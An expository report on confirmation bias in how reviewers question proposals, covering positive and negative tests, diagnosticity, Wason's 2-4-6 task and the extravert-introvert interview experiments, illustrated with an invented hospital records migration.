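# Confirmatory question-asking by human reviewers of proposals

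## What it means to ask confirming questions about a plan

Confirmatory question-asking means asking questions whose expected answers support what the questioner already believes. Psychologists usually treat it as part of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes or wants. It matters whenever someone must approve another party's plan before it goes ahead. In this report, the reviewer is the person who questions the proposal and decides on it, and the proposer is the person or AI system that puts the plan forward and answers questions about it.

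Asking questions lets a reviewer probe the parts of a plan that the document doesn't explain well, which seems to give her an advantage over a reviewer who can only read it. But if she already likes the plan, she may pick questions that the proposer can answer comfortably. She may then approve it with more confidence without having learned anything more about it.

In an invented example, a hospital stores its patient records on an old system that fails every few weeks. The head of computing proposes to move everything to a new system over one weekend. He expects the records that staff have typed in since 2012 to copy across automatically. Older records are scans of paper, and he doesn't expect those to copy, so clerks will retype the important ones. The manager who has to sign off on the plan is tired of the failures and leans towards approval. She has an hour to question him first.

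### The manager's possible questions

The manager's hypothesis is that records since 2012 arrive intact when copied and older ones don't. She can check it in two ways. A *positive test* checks a case in which the expected result, records arriving intact, should occur if the hypothesis is right. She might ask, "You copied a sample of last year's records in the trial. Did they arrive intact?" A *negative test* checks a case in which that result should not occur if the hypothesis is right. She might ask, "Did you try any of the scans from before 2012, and did any of those arrive intact?"

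This distinction between tests comes from Klayman and Ha (1987), *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, and it does not imply that the negative test is tougher. Suppose some of last year's records arrived without the patients' drug allergies. The positive test would reveal this fault, which could hurt someone. A surprise on the negative test would only mean that the clerks were about to retype records unnecessarily.

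A *diagnostic question* is one whose likely answers differ depending on whether the hypothesis is true or false. Suppose the manager now wants to test the claim that one weekend is long enough. "How many hours did the full trial run take?" is diagnostic, because a proposer with a workable schedule will give a different number from a proposer without one. "Are you confident about the weekend?" is hardly diagnostic. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an answer if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If 98% of proposers with a workable schedule would say they were confident, and 95% of those with an unworkable one would too, the ratio for a yes is 98/95, or about 1.03. A yes should then raise the manager's estimate that the weekend is long enough from, say, 70% to about 71%.

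The remaining kinds concern wording. A *leading question* presupposes or invites one answer, as in "You'll be keeping the old system running as a fallback, of course?" Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, distinguish two wordings that matter when the person answering has something to hide. A *positive-assumption question* presupposes that there is no problem. Their example, which would suit the hospital, is "The project is not likely to run over budget, is it?" A *negative-assumption question* presupposes that there is a problem, as in "How much over budget is this project likely to run?" They contrast both with general questions such as "How is the project going?", which presuppose neither.

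Their theory is that people draw conclusions about whoever asks them a question. If the manager asks "not likely to run over budget, is it?", the head of computing may gather that she knows budgets can slip but would rather not press him. If she asks "how much over budget?", he may gather that she knows and will press. A general question gives him the most room to withhold problems, since it suggests that she doesn't know where to look.

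The two uses of "positive" are unrelated. In "positive test" it refers to which case the manager checks, and in "positive assumption" it refers to how she words the question. "They all arrived, didn't they?" and "How many were damaged?" are worded differently, but both are positive tests because both check last year's records in the trial.

### Why a positive test can still be a hard question

Whether a question is a positive test is also separate from whether it is diagnostic, as a toy example shows. McKenzie's *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* describes a planet with two kinds of creature, Gloms and Fizos, in equal numbers. You meet one, suspect that it is a Glom, and may ask about one feature. The last two columns below follow from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, with a starting chance of 50% that the creature is a Glom.

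| Question | Gloms with the feature | Fizos with the feature | Chance of Glom after "yes" | Chance of Glom after "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do you play the harmonica? | 72% | 68% | 51% | 47% |
| Do you gurgle a lot? | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Do you exhale fire? | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| Do you wear hula hoops? | 10% | 50% | 17% | 64% |

The first three questions are positive tests of the Glom hypothesis, because a yes counts in its favour. The harmonica question provides almost no information, while the other two are informative. The hula-hoop question is a negative test, and it is exactly as informative as the gurgling question, with yes and no reversed.

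The manager can ask questions like the gurgling one. For example, "Did the full trial run finish inside 48 hours?" is a positive test of the claim that a weekend is enough. Suppose 90% of workable schedules would earn a yes, but only 20% of unworkable ones would (these figures are also invented). A yes should then raise her confidence that the schedule will work from 70% to about 91%, and a no should lower it to about 23%. The question is still a hard one, even though she expects a yes and would like to hear it.

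A leading question, by contrast, can sound like an inquiry but be useless. In experiments by the psychologists Snyder and Swann, people who wanted to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert often chose to ask, "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Introverts and extroverts both accept the premise and give similar answers. Klayman and Ha attribute the error to mistaking a nondiagnostic question for a diagnostic one, not to positive testing itself. The manager might similarly ask, "What will the nurses like most about the new system?", which any proposer can answer. Some leading questions are more useful. "How many were damaged?" presupposes damage, but she may still learn a good deal from the number.

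### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Much of this research builds on an experiment that used a number puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates, tested one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule about the relation between three numbers, and asked them to discover the rule. The students wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each set, and after every set Wason told them whether it conformed. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If they were wrong, they could continue until they found the rule, gave up or reached 45 minutes.

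The hidden rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but most students thought of a much narrower rule. One of them, aged 19, tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, then 20 22 24, then 1 3 5. She heard each time that the numbers fit, and announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. She was wrong, but more sets of that kind could not have shown her so, because any three numbers that go up by two are also in increasing order. She needed to try a set that her own rule excluded but the hidden rule allowed, such as 2 4 7. Trying 6 4 2 would not have helped, because both rules excluded it.

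Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried an average of eight sets before announcing, compared with fewer than four for the 22. Fifteen of the 22 had not tried any set that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. In 18 of the 22 cases, the student's reason for the first set was still all or part of the rule they announced.

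Being told that a rule was wrong helped many of the students. Thirteen announced only one wrong rule, and ten of those found the right one at their next announcement. But three others announced the same rule again in different words. Wason remarks that in real life no authority tells people whether their inferences are right. The hospital manager won't find out whether the inferences behind the plan are right until at least the Monday after the move.

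It is less clear how much of this applies to a reviewer. Wason designed the task so that confirming evidence alone would almost certainly mislead people. Klayman and Ha later pointed out that when a hypothesis is too broad instead of too narrow, positive tests are the ones that expose the mistake. Wason also answered every query truthfully and had nothing to gain from the answers, whereas a proposer usually wants the plan approved. The task is therefore good evidence that intelligent people can grow confident by asking questions that could never have shown them to be wrong, but not evidence of how often reviewers ask such questions.

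It is also hard to infer people's intentions from what they ask. Another of Wason's students tried 99 101 103 to check her "progression of two" idea on odd numbers. The answer eliminated the hypothesis "consecutive even numbers" and supported "add two each time". Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, traces this objection to a 1962 commentary by Wetherick, who argued that one cannot tell whether somebody is trying to eliminate a hypothesis without knowing why they chose the test. Anyone who read a transcript of the manager's hour would face the same problem. She might have asked "Did the trial include the emergency department?" because she wanted reassurance, or because she had heard that the department's records are a mess.

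### Three meanings of confirmation bias

Writers apply the term "confirmation bias" to at least three different things, and the manager could show any one of them without the others.

One way a reviewer can show confirmation bias is in which questions she asks. Some researchers measure this by counting tests. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a set of rule-discovery games for AI language models, defines confirmation bias as the proportion of a model's tests that are positive. A higher proportion strongly predicted failure, but the games were designed so that positive tests would seldom expose a wrong guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which adapts Wason's task for language models, uses Wason's ratio of tests that conflict with the current hypothesis to tests that fit it, and notes that a test that fits the hypothesis can also falsify it. A lopsided count is therefore a reason to look more closely at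 a reviewer's questions, but it doesn't establish an error by itself.

Another meaning concerns how she weighs the answers. If the trial run took 46 hours, she can take that to mean "it fits in the weekend" or "there are two hours to spare if anything goes wrong". McKenzie reports an experiment with figures like those in the hula-hoop row of the table. After the answer that favoured their hypothesis, participants put its chance at 62%, close to the correct 64%. After the unfavourable answer they put it at 27%, when the correct value was 17%, so they gave that answer too little weight.

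On McKenzie's account, one-sided questions do lasting harm only if the person asking them doesn't allow for their one-sidedness when she weighs the answers. One of his cases is close to the manager's situation. People in conversation tend to answer yes, so a questioner who asks yes/no questions in which a yes supports her view will become overconfident if she doesn't allow for this tendency. Doubting unwelcome evidence is sometimes reasonable, though. Someone who hears that the Earth is cone-shaped may reasonably doubt the informant first, and McKenzie thinks it is hard to say in general how much doubt is too much.

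The third meaning is wanting a particular answer. In their research review, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) separate accuracy goals, the wish to be correct, from directional goals, the wish to reach a certain conclusion. They think a person can hold both strongly at once. The manager may sincerely want every allergy carried over in the move and also badly want the old system gone. Wason's students had no evident stake in any particular rule, so a directional goal doesn't explain their mistakes well. Nickerson considers the bias well documented both with and without such a stake.

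Nickerson uses the term "confirmation bias" for selectivity that people don't notice in themselves, unlike a lawyer's deliberate selection of evidence to build a case. A manager who asks soft questions so that the file will look tidy to an auditor is being selective on purpose, which is a different problem.

These distinctions matter when trying to improve the manager's hour with the head of computing. A list of harder questions changes what she asks, but it may not help if she dismisses bad answers or made up her mind at the last system failure. In either case, she could ask every question on the list and still approve the plan.

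Two questions need evidence. Does being able to ask questions help a reviewer who leans towards approval find faults she would have missed by only reading the plan, or does it mostly reassure her? Does she find more faults if someone prompts her to ask disconfirming questions, meaning ones whose answers could show that the plan won't work?

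## A formal account of when positive tests expose a fault

Whether a question can expose a fault depends partly on how well the reviewer's expectations match the facts. Klayman and Ha analyze this using two sets: H, the cases that the hypothesis picks out, and T, the cases that really have the property in question. For the hospital manager, H is the records typed since 2012, which she expects to arrive intact, and T is the records that actually do. Her hypothesis is exactly right only if H and T are the same set.

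A positive test picks a case from H, so the only error it can reveal is a typed record that arrives damaged. A negative test picks a case from outside H and can reveal only a scan that copies correctly. Either discovery *falsifies* the hypothesis, or shows it to be wrong. Tests that find no error don't prove the hypothesis right unless she checks every case.

H and T can stand in five relations. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

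| How H and T relate | What really arrives intact | Can a positive test falsify? | Can a negative test falsify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H lies inside T | All records, scans included | No | Yes |
| H and T partly overlap | Records of any date, except the emergency department's | Yes | Yes |
| T lies inside H | Only records typed since 2018 | Yes | No |
| H and T share nothing | Only some of the scans | Yes, every time | Yes |
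| H and T are the same | Exactly the records typed since 2012 | No | No |

Wason's puzzle belongs in the top row, because most of his students thought of a rule narrower than his. Klayman and Ha illustrate the reverse case with a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell his products, when only prime-time commercials work. Trying newspapers and radio won't reveal his mistake, because they will fail as he predicted. He has to run more television commercials, which are positive tests, to find the ones that don't sell anything.

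The advice to "try to prove yourself wrong" can therefore mean testing cases that you expect to lack the property, or testing the cases most likely to show that you are wrong. Klayman and Ha argue that Karl Popper and other writers on scientific method were recommending the second, while psychologists had mostly been counting the first. The two are easy to confuse because they are identical in Wason's task.

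### Why positive tests often falsify more

People usually can't tell which row of the table describes their situation, but they may have a rough idea of how large H and T are. Klayman and Ha show that this can be enough to choose between the tests.

Suppose H and T are equally large. Then for every case that H wrongly includes, it wrongly leaves one out. Call the number of each *m*, and let H contain *n* of the *N* cases. A random positive test draws from the *n* cases in H and falsifies H with probability *m*/*n*. A random negative test draws from the other cases and falsifies H with probability *m*/(*N* − *n*). Since *m* is the same for both, the test that draws from the smaller set is more likely to falsify H. This is the positive test if H contains fewer than half of all cases.

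If H and T each contain 10 of 100 cases and have 5 in common, a positive test has a 5 in 10 chance of falsifying the hypothesis, while a negative test has a 5 in 90 chance.

Klayman and Ha's own equation also covers sets of unequal size. Write p(h) and p(t) for the proportions of all cases that fall in H and T, z⁺ for the chance that a positive test falsifies, and z⁻ for the chance that a negative test does. Then:

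z⁺ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z⁻ × (1 − p(h))/p(h)

When p(h) equals p(t), the first two terms cancel and z⁺ is z⁻ multiplied by (1 − p(t))/p(t). If the target property occurs in 10% of cases, that multiplier is 9. Positive tests are still more likely than negative tests to expose a fault if H is larger than T and covers no more than half of all cases. If H is smaller than T, which test is more likely to expose a fault depends on the particular values.

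Wason's task is special because it violates the assumption of equal size. "Add two each time" covers only a small fraction of the sets that fit his rule and lies wholly inside it, so z⁺ is zero. The rule itself is not especially broad. Three different numbers can come in six orders, only one of which is increasing, so p(t) is about one sixth. A negative test chosen at random would therefore have had roughly a one in six chance of exposing the mistake.

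Klayman and Ha think the favourable conditions are common because people mostly try to explain unusual things and put little faith in a hypothesis that predicts far too many or too few cases. Schizophrenia, for example, affects less than 1% of people, so someone with a theory of who develops it will find errors much faster among those the theory marks as at risk than among everybody else. The claim that these conditions are common is a judgement about the world, not part of the mathematics. McKenzie describes some support for it from experiments in which people tended, often strongly, to word if-then hypotheses in terms of rare events.

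Klayman and Ha regard positive testing as a default that people use when they lack specific information or have too much to keep track of. They think it persists because it usually works, and they don't claim that people work out when positive tests are the better choice.

In *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy*, Navarro and Perfors (2011) give a proof for a learner who tests one hypothesis and can keep only a few of the many possible rules in mind. Her best question is about a case that half of the remaining rules include, because either answer would eliminate half of them. If most rules cover only a minority of cases, a randomly chosen case will fit fewer than half of them, and the likely "no" will eliminate very little. Positive testing, which means choosing a case that fits the rule she has in mind, brings the share closer to half. It is therefore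 close to the best she can do, even though she is thinking about only a fraction of the possible rules.

That advantage disappears once she can list every remaining possibility. Suppose the trial run at the hospital failed and the manager has a complete list of eight possible causes. Three questions that each halve the list will identify the cause, whereas asking about one cause at a time could take seven.

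Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking Confirmation Is Rational for Deterministic Hypotheses*, prove a stronger result for a narrower case. When each hypothesis makes a single definite prediction about the next event in a sequence, testing the predicted event is optimal, whether one wants the most information or the best chance of falsifying the current hypothesis. A plan with dated milestones comes fairly close to making such predictions, but most of what a reviewer judges is vaguer.

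### Plans that should work in most conditions

People normally expect a plan they are thinking of approving to work in most conditions, which reverses the argument about frequency.

Suppose the hospital keeps 100 kinds of record, 90 of them typed and 10 scanned. The manager expects the typed kinds to arrive intact and the scanned kinds not to. Exactly 90 kinds will in fact arrive intact, but they aren't quite the 90 she has in mind. (All the figures here are invented.)

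| | Arrive intact | Don't arrive intact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager expects them to arrive intact | 85 | 5 |
| Manager expects them not to | 5 | 5 |

A random positive test now has a 5 in 90 chance of showing that she is wrong, and a random negative test has a 5 in 10 chance. If she only wanted to falsify her hypothesis, she should ask about the scans. In *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination*, Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues (2014) also conclude from the theory that an optimal learner should favour negative tests when the target covers most cases.

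They also checked whether people adjust this way. Their 180 participants sorted 64 drawings of imaginary plankton into two categories, knowing that 25%, 50% or 75% belonged to the target category, and could ask to see labelled examples from either. More people favoured non-members when the target was the majority than when it was the minority. But the most common strategy in every group was to ask for equal numbers of both, and the shift was statistically clear only in trials with scores near the maximum. Unlike these participants, a reviewer would also have to estimate the percentage.

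But the manager would be wrong to follow the frequency rule. A negative test can reveal only that she was needlessly pessimistic about the scans. The five dangerous faults, including the drug allergies, are all in records she expects to be fine, so only positive tests can find them.

Klayman and Ha allow for this by considering how harmful each error is. A personnel director who worries more about hiring an incompetent person than about passing over a good one should look for failures among the applicants judged competent. Someone screening for a serious infectious disease should instead re-examine people who tested negative. The manager is in the personnel director's position. She uses positive tests because they reveal the errors that hurt patients, but she has to accept that each test is unlikely to reveal one.

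The manager can't improve the low odds by reversing her hypothesis. Klayman and Ha expect people to do this when a property is very common. If 80% of the population had some disease, they suggest, people would try to explain immunity instead. The manager could likewise make "records that will be damaged" her target. Checking a typed record would then count as a negative test, but the record would still have a 5 in 90 chance of a fault.

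At those odds, checking ten different kinds of typed record, chosen at random, gives her a 45% chance of finding at least one of the five faults. She would need to check 33 kinds for a 90% chance.

But she doesn't have to choose at random. Suppose 20 of the 90 typed kinds come from departments with unusual forms, and four of the five faults are among them. Nine random checks within those 20 have a 93% chance of finding a fault, compared with 13% for nine random checks among the other 70. All of these are positive tests, so counting positive and negative questions would not show whether a manager went looking for trouble or picked easy cases.

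A reviewer can also waste a positive test by accepting the proposer's word in place of a result. The 5 in 90 chance of finding damage applies when somebody copies a record and looks at it. Suppose the manager instead asks the head of computing, "Will the allergy records copy?" If he shares her belief about everything typed since 2012, he will honestly say yes. He would say the same about each of the 90 kinds, so she could ask about all of them without discovering a fault.

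The manager can find missed faults faster if the trial run has already produced some failures. Klayman and Ha also analyse tests that start from a known outcome and check whether the hypothesis predicted it. In the invented hospital, ten kinds of record don't copy, and the manager expected five of them to be fine. If the trial covered every kind of record and left a complete error log, each kind in the log has a 5 in 10 chance of being a fault she had missed, and three picked at random have a 92% chance of including at least one. Asking "Which records came out damaged?" can therefore replace 33 random checks, as long as somebody tried the vulnerable records and recorded the results.

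The strength of the plan's claim also matters. In *Why a Confirmation Strategy Dominates Psychological Science*, Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (2015) point out that a single success establishes that something *sometimes* happens, while a single failure refutes a claim that it *always* happens. They use this to defend psychologists, since 44 of the 46 they surveyed said they usually look for confirmation. Most of those surveyed were testing whether an effect occurs in some conditions, and confirming evidence is right for that purpose. The defence doesn't apply to the manager, because she needs to know that virtually all typed records will copy. If the head of computing shows her one batch of last year's records that copied perfectly, he has proved only that typed records can copy.

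### How much an answer should change the reviewer's mind

So far, a single failure has been enough to refute a hypothesis. Real evidence is noisier, since a record might arrive damaged only because the network dropped out that night. Klayman and Ha extend their analysis to such cases, where a failure counts against the hypothesis without refuting it and a success counts somewhat in its favour. The comparison between positive and negative tests changes very little. The better test is the one whose chance of failure is furthest above the failure rate that even the best possible hypothesis would have.

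They measure the value of a test by how far it can be expected to change one's belief. The same measure can be used to compare questions put to a proposer. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 70% chance the plan is sound, and is choosing between "Was it tested?" and "Which tests failed?" A good answer to the first is a yes, and a good answer to the second is a clean account, in which the head of computing names the failures and explains how his team fixed each one. The percentages in the second and third columns are invented, and the rest follow from Bayes' theorem.

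| Question | Good answer if the plan is sound | Good answer if it is flawed | Chance plan is sound after a good answer | Chance plan is sound after a bad answer | Average change in belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was it tested? | 95% | 85% | 72% | 44% | 4 points |
| Which tests failed? | 80% | 30% | 86% | 40% | 21 points |

The likelihood ratio for a yes to "Was it tested?" is 95/85, or about 1.12, so the manager learns almost nothing from it. A no would be alarming, but she has only an 8% chance of hearing one. If she asks which tests failed, she has a 35% chance of hearing something other than a clean account. Averaged over the possible answers, that question changes her belief about five times as much as the first.

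Klayman and Ha prove that, on this measure, favourable and unfavourable results always contribute equally to the average. When she asks "Was it tested?", a yes is very likely and would raise her confidence slightly, while a no is very unlikely and would lower it a lot, so each contributes about two points. If she is nearly certain that the proposer will say yes, she should therefore expect a yes to change her confidence very little. The reverse holds for a plan she thinks will probably fail, where an unexpected success should change her confidence more than the failure she expected.

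She can still become overconfident by asking several weak questions. After "Was it tested?", she might ask whether the team was happy with the tests, whether the tests covered the main systems, whether the supplier had seen the results and whether anyone had signed them off. Suppose that any proposer who says yes to the first question will say yes to the rest. Then she learns nothing more from the other four answers and should still be at 72%. If she treats all five answers as independent evidence, she will multiply her starting odds of 7 to 3 by 95/85 five times and arrive at 80%, most of the way to the 86% that a clean account of the failures would have justified.

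### Assumptions that a reviewer's situation breaks

Klayman and Ha's basic analysis assumes that every answer is correct, that a hypothesis is either right or wrong no matter how close it comes, and that it must be right about both the cases it includes and the cases it excludes. They later relax some of these assumptions, as with the personnel director and the noisy results. But other assumptions cause more trouble when a proposer is answering.

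Navarro and Perfors require a truthful answerer, then show that their result survives if some of the answers are mistaken. Those mistakes can fall in either direction, whereas a proposer's mistakes are likely to favour approval. If 60% of flawed plans came with a clean-sounding account of the failures, instead of 30%, hearing such an account should raise the manager's estimate to only 76%.

The calculations also require that someone can at least estimate the sizes of the sets. The manager could work out how many checks to make only because the example supplied 100 kinds of record and exactly five faults. A real proposal doesn't come with a list of every condition it will have to survive. If neither the manager nor the head of computing has thought of the pharmacy's separate database, it won't be among the cases she samples from. Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2019), in *Asking the right questions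 about the psychology of human inquiry*, make a related complaint about psychology's most influential account of inquiry, which holds that people investigate the world much as a good scientist plans an experiment. They argue that its use in so many areas calls for critical evaluation. A reviewer with a vague feeling that something is wrong has no set of hypotheses to plan an experiment around.

Another difficulty is that the manager has to weigh how serious an error would be and how long a test takes. A missed allergy is worse than an afternoon of unnecessary retyping, and she can allow for that by deciding which records to check. The time is harder to allow for. Asking the head of computing whether something works takes seconds, while copying and inspecting the records might take days, so the manager is always tempted to settle for the answer.

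A reviewer who handles many proposals faces a further problem, which Klayman and Ha illustrate with a university admissions panel. The panel can see how the students it admitted turn out, but not how the rejected ones would have done. All its experience comes from positive tests, so it may become too strict as it corrects mistaken admissions without ever seeing mistaken rejections. Similarly, the hospital manager can learn that projects she approved have failed, but not that projects she rejected would have succeeded. This should make her stricter over the years, provided someone tells her about the failures.

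## Laboratory experiments on what people choose to ask and read

A reviewer might know which questions are most likely to expose a fault and still not ask them. Psychologists have mostly studied what people ask by having them investigate a stranger's personality. The best-known of these experiments are four by Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*.

### Testing for extraverts and introverts

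All the participants were women taking introductory psychology at the University of Minnesota. In the first study, 58 of them prepared to interview another student, who was supposedly waiting in a different room. Each woman read a card describing either a typical extravert (outgoing, talkative, confident) or a typical introvert (shy, reserved, happier with a book than at a loud party). She had to find out whether the other student was like the person on the card, and chose 12 questions to ask from a list of 26.

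Nine student judges had already sorted the list. They classed 11 questions as ones people would typically ask somebody *already known* to be an extravert, such as "In what situations are you most talkative?", and 10 as ones for a known introvert, such as "What things do you dislike about loud parties?" The other five were neutral, and at least one of them, about which charities the person liked to support, had nothing to do with extraversion or introversion.

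Women with the extravert card chose more extravert questions and fewer introvert questions than women with the introvert card. Snyder and Swann told some of them that the card summarised a personality test the student had taken, and others only that it described a familiar type of person. Which explanation they got made no noticeable difference to their choices.

In the second study, 40 women chose their questions and then put them to 40 other women over an intercom. Twelve judges listened to recordings of some of the answers, without hearing the questions. They rated the women whose interviewers were testing for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than those whose interviewers were testing for introversion. The differences on the other six scales were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

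In the third study, 30 women received the extravert card. Half of them also heard that 23 of the 30 members of the student's sorority were extraverts, and half heard that only 7 were. The first group thought the student was more likely to be an extravert, so the women understood what the numbers implied. But Snyder and Swann concluded that both groups favoured extravert questions as much as women who had heard nothing about the odds.

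In the last study, Snyder and Swann offered $25 to whoever chose the questions that would reveal the most about the student. The 30 women who competed favored questions about the trait on their cards as strongly as the women who had been offered no money. Only two chose equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions, and Snyder and Swann awarded the prize to one of them by coin toss.

Snyder and Swann reported that they had not yet found any procedure that made people give up the confirming strategy. They speculated that it is easier to imagine a person behaving consistently with the hypothesis than violating it. In their account, behavior that is easy to imagine seems common, so questions about it seem likely to reveal what the person is typically like.

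The strength of people's preference for confirmatory questions is easy to overestimate. Burchell (1986), in *Confirmation Bias and the Testing of Hypotheses about Other People*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Warwick, gives the average numbers of questions chosen in the sorority study. The bottom row of the table shows the numbers expected if 12 questions were picked at random.

| | Extravert questions | Introvert questions | Neutral questions |
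| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told that 23 of 30 were extraverts | 6.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Told that 7 of 30 were extraverts | 6.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Random choice | 5.1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The women testing for an extravert chose one or two more extravert questions than expected by chance, and on average they still chose three or four introvert questions. Snyder and Swann had compared each of the two groups with women from their earlier studies, but Burchell compared the groups with each other. He found that women who thought extraverts were rare in the sorority chose slightly fewer extravert questions, although the difference only just passed a one-sided statistical test. The odds may therefore have mattered a little after all.

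### What was wrong with the list

The women had to ask leading questions because 21 of the 26 questions on the list suited somebody whose personality was already known, though they did not have to favour the trait on their cards. A woman who wanted to ask "Do you dislike loud parties?" could only ask what the student disliked about them, and most extraverts could name something. The $25 incentive could not get her to ask better questions because the list contained so few.

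The participant also had to choose all 12 questions before hearing any answers. Few people question each other this way outside a laboratory. For example, a hospital manager who hears that a trial run "mostly" worked can drop her next planned question and ask about the part that didn't.

The judges in the second study had a different handicap, since they didn't know which questions the women were answering. Burchell imagines a woman who says that she joined a youth club at 12, got on with nobody and can't recall anything else of the kind. Her answer would suggest an introvert if she had been asked for every group she had joined, but an extravert if she had been asked for every time she had failed to get on with a group. The interviewers knew what they had asked and could allow for it, but Snyder and Swann did not measure what the interviewers concluded.

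### Do people prefer diagnostic questions?

Trope and Bassok proposed in 1982 that people look mainly for diagnostic questions. The Minnesota list could hardly have revealed such a preference. In two studies published in 1984, they used a list that could, because some of its questions distinguished extraverts from introverts well and others did so poorly. Each question asked about either the trait the participant was testing for or its opposite.

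Some participants first read a description of the hypothesised trait, some read a description of its opposite, and some read both. In all three conditions, participants preferred the more diagnostic questions. They favoured questions about the hypothesised trait only when they had read about that trait alone.

If this result carries over to plans, it applies to reviewers of proposals. A proposal describes the plan working and seldom gives equal space to how it could fail, so a reviewer who has read only the proposal is in a similar position to the participants who read about one trait. This is an analogy, since no one in these studies read a proposal.

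There is some evidence that describing the alternative is not enough. Burchell reports that Snyder and Campbell added to each card a list of what such a person is *not*, so that the extravert card mentioned rarely being shy or quiet. Participants' choices of questions were just as one-sided as before. Snyder and Campbell suggested that everyone already knows what extraverts and introverts are like, so rewording a card changes little. A separate description of the opposite type may work better than a list of negatives.

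### Burchell's attempts to repeat the result

Burchell first repeated the interviews but let interviewers choose each question as they went along. Forty pairs of students at the University of Birmingham met face to face. He kept nine extravert and nine introvert questions from the Minnesota list, and each interviewer asked nine of the 18. The people answering had all scored clearly as extraverts or introverts on a standard questionnaire, so he knew what a good interviewer should find.

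The hypothesis made almost no difference to the questions. Interviewers testing for an extravert asked an average of 4.8 extravert questions, and those testing for an introvert asked about 4.4. On average, 59% of their first four questions favoured the hypothesis, compared with 46% of the last five. Burchell took this to mean that once a real person is sitting opposite, the interviewer attends to her instead of the card. He also considered another possible explanation, that interviewers used up the acceptable questions on one side of a short list and had to turn to the other.

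To decide between these explanations, he ran a second experiment with the same 18 questions and 32 pairs of women, and made the interviewers choose all nine questions in advance. The bias returned, about as strong as in Minnesota. Interviewers testing for an extravert chose 5.75 extravert questions on average, compared with 4.13 for those testing for an introvert. The short list is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier result. People seem to have chosen one-sidedly when they had to plan the whole interview, and much less so when they could respond to answers.

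In the second experiment, the interviewers also rated the women they had questioned, so Burchell could test whether one-sided questions led to one-sided conclusions, a step Snyder and Swann had left out. He found that they didn't. When he allowed for how extraverted each woman had rated herself, the hypothesis made no difference to how interviewers thought she would fill in the same questionnaire. On a second set of scales, the women whose interviewers tested for introversion were rated slightly *more* extraverted, though this could easily have been chance. With only 16 interviews for each hypothesis, Burchell could have missed a small effect, so his claim to have settled the matter conclusively is too strong.

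All but three of the 32 interviewers had asked at least three questions of each kind, so they could compare how easily the women answered each kind. Burchell suggests that they noticed differences in ease instead of just counting confirming answers. This is encouraging for reviewers, because a lopsided set of questions need not produce a lopsided judgement. But Burchell had told the women to answer openly, and unlike a proposer, they had no reason to want the interviewer to believe one thing or the other.

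One interviewer asked only extravert questions to test whether a woman was an extravert. Afterwards she said it would have been more valuable to ask about times when the woman was introverted as well. Of the 15 interviewers who commented on their questions, only three made this kind of complaint, and six were entirely satisfied.

### Questions that people write themselves

Reviewers usually make up their own questions, so Burchell asked 40 students to write nine each and mixed these with the 26 from Minnesota. Two judges then classified all the questions without knowing their source. They classed half of the Minnesota questions as leading, but only 2.8% of the students' questions. More than half of the students' questions were neutral, meaning they offered a choice between the two traits, left the answer open, or had nothing to do with either trait.

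Students still favored questions that matched the type they were testing for, but less strongly. Those testing for an introvert wrote more introvert questions than those testing for an extravert (1.95 compared with 0.82), but the two groups did not clearly differ in how many extravert questions they wrote. Students who had read descriptions of both types wrote more neutral questions than those who had read only one (about 5.9 compared with 4.8). This supports Bassok and Trope's result among people who wrote their own questions instead of choosing from a list.

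People who avoid writing leading questions will readily use them if someone else supplies them. Burchell gave 40 other students a list of 48 questions, a third of which were leading, and asked them to choose eight. Leading questions made up 32% of their choices, almost exactly what random picking would have produced. Questions that had nothing to do with extraversion made up 12%.

Some interviewers in Burchell's first experiment noticed the problem only while they were speaking. One began to ask in what situations the other student wished he could be more outgoing, stopped, and asked instead whether he sometimes wished it. If reviewers behave the same way, one who reads from a prepared list may ask worse questions than she would have written herself, so the quality of the list and who wrote it would matter a good deal.

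Swann and Giuliano defended the original finding in *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction* (1987). In their first experiment, 49 students at the University of Texas each wrote five questions to test for dominance or submissiveness and five to test for extraversion or introversion. Two judges then decided which trait a "yes" to each question would indicate. The table gives the average number of questions about each trait, excluding the minority that gave both traits an equal chance or were irrelevant.

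| What the students were testing for | Questions about dominance | Questions about submissiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Submissiveness | 2.40 | 1.04 |

| What the students were testing for | Questions about extraversion | Questions about introversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | 3.52 | 0.52 |
| Introversion | 2.25 | 0.83 |

In each table, students asked more about a trait when they were testing for it than when they were testing for its opposite. Swann and Giuliano take this to show that people produce confirming questions even without a list to choose from. But students testing for submissiveness still wrote more than twice as many questions about dominance as about submissiveness, and those testing for introversion asked mainly about extraversion, so most of the questions from these two groups were not confirming. Swann and Giuliano suggest that dominance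 and extraversion may have seemed more informative or more comfortable to ask about.

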